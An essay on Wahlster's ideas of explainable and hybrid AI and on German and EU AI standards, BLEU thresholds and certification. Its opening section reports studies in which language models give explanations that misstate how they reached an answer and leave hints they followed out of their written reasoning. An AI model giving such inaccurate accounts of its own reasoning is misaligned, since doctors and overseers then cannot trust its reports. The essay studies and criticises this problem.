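In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn at school. This explanation was plausible, but the model had not done the sum that way.

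Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more like HAM-RPM's trace. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether this written reasoning really is such a trace. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

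Both models are old, and a model can follow a hint without writing out any steps. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had much more trouble hiding their reasoning when a task was too hard to solve without writing it out. So written reasoning is useful evidence, but a doctor cannot assume that it mentions the fact that decided the model's answer.

People are also bad at noticing when an explanation reveals a flaw in an AI system. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time on their own. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Among those who also saw which parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on, which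 should have exposed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops was small enough to be chance. The meta-analysis of human-AI teams by Vaccaro and colleagues found no reliable benefit from explanations either.

This evidence counts against Wahlster's 2015 remark that the system "must convince the doctor", because a persuasive explanation of a wrong proposal is worse than no explanation. His own 1980 paper shows how easily a program can adapt its words to the listener. In one example, HAM-RPM plays a hotel manager who is anxious to let a room. It describes the desk as "fairly large" to a caller who has a lot of work to do, but tells a caller who hates big desks that it "isn't particularly big".

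One way around the problem is to examine the model directly instead of relying on its explanations. In an interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme (the Learning Systems Platform), the AI researcher Wojciech Samek describes methods for working out what each component of a neural network does. Testers could then check whether a model for detecting skin cancer follows the rule dermatologists use, which covers features such as a mole's asymmetry and border. Specialists have to do this slow work before a product reaches the clinic, and it does not give a doctor an answer in real time.

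### Hybrid AI

Wahlster's technical answer is hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with explicitly stored knowledge and logical inference. He presents it as the last of four phases of AI research. The first three columns of the table below follow his 2017 speech in Mainz, and the dates come from his 2024 slides.

| Phase | Main idea | Limit | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One general method for solving all problems | Human intelligence does not follow a single pattern | 1970–1980 |
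| 2 | Experts' knowledge, stored as facts and rules | Building and maintaining it by hand costs too much | 1980–1990 |
| 3 | Machine learning from large amounts of data | Hardly captures knowledge gathered over millennia | 1990–2010 |
| 4 | Hybrid systems that combine phases 2 and 3 | | 2010–2030 |

The dates do not fit the first phase as Wahlster described it in 2017, since researchers tried general problem solvers in the 1950s and 1960s. In 2024 he assigned question-answering programs to this phase instead. The fourth phase is more doubtful, because most of the famous successes since 2010, from image recognition to ChatGPT, came from neural networks that learned from more and more data, which is the method of his third phase.

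In Mainz, Wahlster used Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, to argue for giving computers stored knowledge. He saw no sense in having a computer relearn the equations through physical experiments when people can put them into its knowledge base. But language models learned the equations in a way he did not consider, by training on texts that contained them. This greatly weakens his argument about wasted effort, but not the argument about explanation. People can read an equation in a knowledge base and see when a program uses it, but they cannot simply look it up among a network's weights.

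According to the 2021 slides, stored knowledge can complete or correct what a system has learned, and make its results plausible or explain them. Wahlster showed a translation program that missed an ambiguity in a text because it lacked the fact that cannibalism is extremely rare. Storing such a fact would let a system reject the absurd reading and explain why. Learning can also guide the search through a large store of knowledge.

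In 2018, Wahlster described a division of labour for systems that act. A learned component "intuitively" suggests actions, and a planning program simulates their consequences with an explicit model of the world. Suppose the learned component suggests overtaking a lorry shortly before the car's exit. The planner can calculate whether the car will get back into the right lane in time, and can give this calculation as its reason. This explanation is as true as HAM-RPM's, but it covers only the planner's part. If the learned component has mistaken a fast lorry for a slow one, the explanation will describe the planner's calculation correctly, but the decision will still be bad.

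The combination has worked best in mathematics. A language model proposes a proof, and a proof checker, a program with fixed logical rules, accepts it only if every step follows. The model's account of how it found the proof then no longer matters. In an overview of hybrid AI, Plattform Lernende Systeme listed mathematical ability and explainability together as unsolved, citing work from 2023. AI has since become much better at mathematics, but a checked proof may still be very hard to understand. The operator in Wahlster's control room could safely act on a proposal that such a checker had verified, even without understanding it. Medical proposals are harder to check this way because nobody can describe a patient's condition as completely as a theorem.

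Medicine has to rely on weaker checks. Muskaan Chopra of the Lamarr Institute, a German AI research centre, works on screening for diabetic eye disease. She told Müller in *Rule-Based Models Should Be the Backbone* (2026) that her system combines a learned model with a rule-based safety net that passes uncertain cases to a clinician. This resembles Wahlster's transfer of control, though it depends on recognising which cases are uncertain.

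In 2024, Wahlster proposed supplementing language models with internet searches, quality-checked information from Wikipedia and a knowledge graph (a network of stored facts) that people have checked for false causal links. Many chatbots now search the web and cite what they find. Users can check a cited source, but the citation does not prove that the model based its answer on that source.

Wahlster listed weak explanation among the open problems of deep learning in 2021, and again among those of machine learning in 2024. Rolf Drechsler, who heads a research department at DFKI, described a similar problem to Lena Wenke (2026) in *Erklärbare KI* ("Explainable AI"). He said an AI would ideally explain the whole situation to itself before deciding, but today's systems decide first and then explain their decisions with probabilities. He hopes for systems that learn an internal model of the world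 and act within limits set by explicit rules.

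## How would he have trustworthy AI tested and certified?

A hospital can hardly check on its own whether an AI system gives true explanations or detects when it is uncertain. Wahlster wants experts to test such properties against standards, which are published technical specifications agreed by experts in a standards body. Certification is an independent body's confirmation that a product meets stated requirements.

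Wahlster has had more influence on testing and certification than most researchers, because he chairs the group that steers Germany's plan for AI standards. The federal government made standards one of the twelve fields of its 2018 AI strategy and turned to DIN, the German standards institute, and DKE, its counterpart for electrical engineering. The plan they drew up lists the standards that exist and those that are missing. At the launch, Wahlster promised to rank the gaps by urgency, especially those concerning quality, traceability, explainability and reliability (DIN, DKE and BMWi, *Künstliche Intelligenz braucht Normen und Standards* ["Artificial Intelligence Needs Standards"], 2019).

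### Two editions of the roadmap

Wahlster and Christoph Winterhalter, the chairman of DIN's executive board, edited DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). About 300 experts in seven working groups found over 70 needs for standards. The steering group of twenty people under Wahlster then agreed on five recommendations with the heads of the working groups:

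- Common data models should let AI systems from different companies work together.
- A basic security standard for all AI systems should combine existing IT security tests with new ones for AI.
- A quick first check should establish an application's criticality, meaning how much harm it could do, so that developers of harmless systems face no extra requirements.
- A national programme called "Trusted AI" should develop reproducible tests of reliability, robustness, performance and functional safety.
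- Experts should study practical uses of AI to find out which further standards industry needs.

"Trusted AI" was to have the highest priority. The working groups argued that without good tests, nobody can support a claim that an AI system is trustworthy. They wanted testers to examine both the product and how its maker manages development, and they hoped Germany would have the world's first such certification programme.

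More than 570 experts in nine working groups contributed to the second edition of DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They identified 116 standardization needs and made six recommendations. One recommendation was a certification programme for trustworthy AI across all sectors, which suggests that "Trusted AI" had not yet achieved its aim. Others dealt with data quality, road traffic, energy use and medical systems that keep learning after release.

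The recommendation closest to Wahlster's idea of human-centred AI was to treat people as part of the system in every phase, from setting its goals to running it. The working groups proposed publicly funded pilot projects to find out how developers can involve users and others affected by a system. They also wanted standards for human oversight, and admitted that standards bodies had so far neglected this social side of technology.

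As chairman, Wahlster shares responsibility for the recommendations in both editions, but the groups wrote the detailed chapters. The forewords, which he signed with Winterhalter, are better evidence of his own views. In 2020 the two men wrote that human-centred AI had been at the forefront of the work. They called for all AI systems to provide explanations, withstand faults, protect privacy and avoid discrimination. They also conceded that much research was still needed to develop the necessary quality metrics and test profiles.

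The 2022 foreword, which is more about business, says that certification gives companies legal certainty and secures market shares. Wahlster and Winterhalter also expected standards to "objectify the often critical public debate on AI risks", so that managers would invest more. This expectation is strange, because a good test will sometimes show that the critics are right, and managers should then invest less.

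### Stricter rules for higher stakes

Wahlster's main principle is that the rules for an AI application should get stricter as the possible harm grows. He illustrated this with machine translation in his June 2021 keynote in Lübeck. The introduction to the 2020 roadmap uses the same example in a five-level pyramid that the federal Data Ethics Commission proposed in 2019, when he was a member.

| Possible harm | What the program translates | Rules |
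|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Witness statements in court | Complete or partial ban |
| Substantial | Contracts and doctors' letters | Continuous supervision |
| Considerable | Technical manuals | Approval before use |
| Some | Public news and social media posts | Disclosure, audits and later checks |
| Little or none | Private emails and chats | No special rules |

In the keynote, Wahlster combined these levels with minimum BLEU scores of 35, 40 and 45. The scores presumably belong to the three middle levels, because private messages need no certificate and use in court is banned whatever the score. A program would then need more than 35 for news, more than 40 for manuals and more than 45 for contracts. According to DIN and DKE, the best systems of 2020 scored just over 45, so hardly any would have qualified for contracts.

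BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", measures how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one. It calculates the share of single words in the machine translation that also occur in the human one, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, reduced if the machine translation is too short.

Suppose a human translates a sentence in a manual as "the pump must not be opened during operation", and the machine leaves out "not". All 7 of the machine's words match, as do 5 of its 6 pairs, 3 of its 5 triples and 1 of its 4 sequences of four. The product of these shares is 0.125, and its fourth root is 0.595. Because the machine wrote 7 words and the human 8, the deduction multiplies this by e^(1 − 8/7), or 0.867. The result is 0.515, or 51.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

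The machine translation reverses the manual's instruction to the mechanic, yet it scores above Wahlster's highest threshold. A correct translation, "never open the pump while it is running", scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the human version.

Testers normally calculate BLEU over a whole collection of texts, often with several human translations for each sentence. The extra translations make the score fairer to correct translations with unusual wording, but the missing "not" would hardly change the score for a thousand sentences. DIN and DKE acknowledged that BLEU cannot measure how serious an error is, and gave a misplaced negation as their example. They considered BLEU good enough for a rough comparison between systems.

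Wahlster's own slides contain a good argument against relying on an average. The program that missed an ambiguity because it lacked a fact about cannibalism was, in his words, the "best translator for legal documents". A lawyer needs to know how often a program makes such mistakes, and she cannot learn that from a high average.

Markus Freitag and colleagues subtitled their 2022 comparison of translation metrics "Stop Using BLEU" because metrics based on neural networks agreed with human judges better than BLEU did. Wahlster presented BLEU only as an example of a simple metric, so his principle still holds with better ones. Ruling out rare errors takes a lot of testing with any metric. To be 95 percent confident that a program makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one sentence in 10,000, a tester would have to check about 30,000 sentences and find no such mistake.

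### What a certifier should examine

Wahlster proposed classifying AI systems before certification by their criticality, capabilities and internal methods. He divided capabilities into perception, understanding, action and communication. The methods can be search and planning, stored knowledge with logical inference, deep machine learning, or a hybrid of these.

He applied the scheme to software that recognises traffic signs, comparing its use in a conventional garbage truck and an autonomous vehicle. The capability and method can be the same in both, but the possible harm differs greatly. The truck driver sees the stop sign herself and can ignore a wrong display, whereas the autonomous vehicle may drive straight through the junction. A certificate for the software alone would therefore mean little, because the tester has to know which vehicle will use it.

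The methods matter because they determine which tests are possible. An inspector can read a list of rules, but must test a neural network mostly with examples. The scheme suits products with one fixed purpose, such as sign recognition. A general language model has several of these capabilities and no single level of criticality, since its users may ask it to translate both a birthday greeting and a doctor's letter.

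Another slide in the keynote deals with medical devices and apps. Wahlster expected any such product to be medically correct, secure and protective of privacy, to conform to existing standards, to rest on good training and test data, and not to tie its buyers to one supplier. For products with AI inside, he added these criteria:

- transparency and the ability to explain itself
- trustworthiness, reliability and resilience
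- no discrimination in the training data
- no false correlations or chains of reasoning without a causal basis
- no fear of losing control, and a smooth transfer of control between the AI and its user

Testers could measure some of these criteria, for example by comparing a program's error rates for women and men, or by timing how long a nurse needs to take over from a device. It is much harder to prove that a system has learned no false correlations. A program for reading chest X-rays may identify sick patients by recognising the portable machine that hospitals use for the sickest, and do well in every test until a hospital uses that machine for everyone. "No fear of losing control" describes the user's feelings, and users may not fear a badly designed device. The list also includes trustworthiness, which cannot be a separate criterion because the whole list is supposed to establish it.

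### The hurdle race

Wahlster ended the same keynote by warning that regulation must not hamper innovation by European AI companies. He said they were in an "unfair hurdle race" against hyperscalers (giant cloud companies) from the United States and China. The hurdles he named included data protection, ethics, regulation, access to data and standards, although he had recommended more standards earlier in the keynote.

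The two positions are compatible if most applications face no special requirements. The criticality check in the 2020 roadmap is meant to ensure this, and the working groups hoped it would answer the accusation of "ethical red taping". The developer of a film recommendation program, for example, would quickly learn that no special rules apply. Companies can also benefit from a standard, since a small firm with a recognised certificate does not have to persuade every customer separately.

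Competition within Europe is less unfair than Wahlster's picture of a race suggests, because American and Chinese companies also have to obey European law when they sell there. A company's size matters more. A €200,000 audit is trivial for Microsoft but may take a year's profit from a start-up in Saarbrücken. This is a good reason to make tests cheap and help small firms pay for them, but a weak reason to test their medical software less strictly, because a manufacturer's small size doesn't make its software safer for patients.

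In the 2022 foreword, Wahlster and Winterhalter gave a different reason for Germany's lag in some areas. They wrote that other nations were ahead in these areas "mostly for a very good reason", because Germany was not working on AI surveillance of civilians. Germany also did not want research on ubiquitous personalised advertising or fully autonomous weapons, and the state did not fund it.

This shows that Wahlster does not think losing a race is always bad. But the description of Germany was too flattering. Since 2018, police in Mannheim have been testing software from a publicly funded Fraunhofer institute that searches video of public squares for movements such as punches and kicks. The statement about weapons depends on the word "fully", because the German company Helsing builds attack drones that use AI to find their targets, though it says that a person decides whether to strike.

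### Can a standards body decide what is fair?

A month before the first roadmap appeared, Leonie Beining of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung published *Vertrauenswürdige KI durch Standards?* ("Trustworthy AI through Standards?"), which questioned how much standards could achieve (Beining, 2020). She thanked her colleague Stefan Heumann, a member of Wahlster's steering group, for his help, so she was not writing as an opponent of the group.

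Beining's most basic objection was about values. She doubted that engineers could turn fairness into clear, general requirements, because people disagree about what is fair, the answer depends on the situation, and no society settles the question for good. She wanted democratically legitimate answers instead, and pointed out that passing a test does not make a system acceptable if it harms society.

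DIN and DKE replied in their 2020 edition that society and politics should define what is ethical, and that technical standards can help put existing values into practice. Parliament would forbid discrimination, for example, and a standard would describe how to look for it.

This division of labour is sensible, but it fails when the standard has to set a numerical threshold. Suppose a program for selecting job applicants wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified men and 12 percent of qualified women. A law that merely forbids discrimination doesn't specify how large a gap is allowed, so somebody has to decide whether two points counts as discrimination. Wahlster's own thresholds have the same problem. Whoever requires a BLEU score of 45 rather than 60 for doctors' letters has decided how many errors patients must accept.

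It therefore matters who takes part. According to Beining, work on standards takes expertise, money and inside knowledge, which industry has and civil society mostly lacks. The membership of Wahlster's steering group supports her point, since the published list of members and guests includes people from IBM, Microsoft, Bosch, Siemens and the association of the TÜV companies, which sell product testing, but nobody from a trade union or a consumer organisation. In his keynote, Wahlster cited a survey of 1,000 managers by the TÜV association as evidence of high demand for testing. The managers may well have wanted more tests, but the association's members would also earn money from them.

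Beining also raised two technical difficulties. Anyone can check that a sheet of A4 paper measures 210 by 297 millimetres, but a tester can measure the quality of an AI system only on particular data. A program that finds the edge of the road reliably in sunshine may fail completely in rain. A certificate can also soon be out of date if the software changes. She suggested permanent monitoring, or regular checks like those of tax inspectors and auditors.

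The second roadmap addressed the problem that a test only assesses a system at one point in time. For medical systems that keep learning, DIN and DKE proposed defining in advance the conditions under which an improved version may go into use without a completely new assessment. They recommended trying this in areas such as cancer detection, intensive care and the treatment of sepsis. For road traffic, they wanted continuous monitoring of risks. Both ideas are better than a single test before sale, but they need authorities with enough staff to review the results. Beining reported that European market inspectors already lacked the resources to check ordinary products.

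### What had become of the plan by late 2026

The European Union's AI Act follows a principle like Wahlster's. It bans some uses of AI, sets strict duties for high-risk ones, requires transparency in certain other cases and leaves the rest alone. High-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't give a figure. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC work out the details in harmonised standards, which they write at the request of the European Commission. If a company follows such a standard, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

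Writing the standards has taken much longer than planned. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for them in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and another in August 2025. The EU then postponed the duties for high-risk AI, largely because the standards were not ready. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

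The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. It covers how a company organises its work on AI, which is only half of what the German working groups wanted to test in 2020. A well-organised company can still sell a translation program that drops the word "not". The standards for the systems themselves were still in development.

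Certification by an independent body will also be rarer than Wahlster implied in his keynote, because the Act lets providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the uses it lists. Beining warned in 2020 that self-declarations require a lot of trust in the manufacturer, because the product reaches the market before any outsider has examined it.

The dispute about who writes the standards has reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in July 2025 about the European Commission's oversight of the process. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group objected that CEN and CENELEC need not publish the names of the people involved or the minutes of their meetings. The Commission replied that the standards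 bodies work at its request and that it reviews the results. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026 but asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The German project closest to the "Trusted AI" programme is Zertifizierte KI ("Certified AI"), which the state of North Rhine-Westphalia funded. The Fraunhofer institute IAIS ran it with DIN and the federal IT security office, and people from IAIS and that office had led the roadmap's working group on certification. In 2021 IAIS published a catalogue for testers that covers fairness, human control, transparency, reliability, security and data protection. Such a catalogue can help a company find faults, but passing its tests does not bring the presumption of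 conformity that comes with meeting a harmonised standard.

General-purpose models, which now do much of the translating that Wahlster used as his example, are even further from certification. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not yet requested standards for them as of October 2026. The Commission instead refers their makers to a code of practice, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity.
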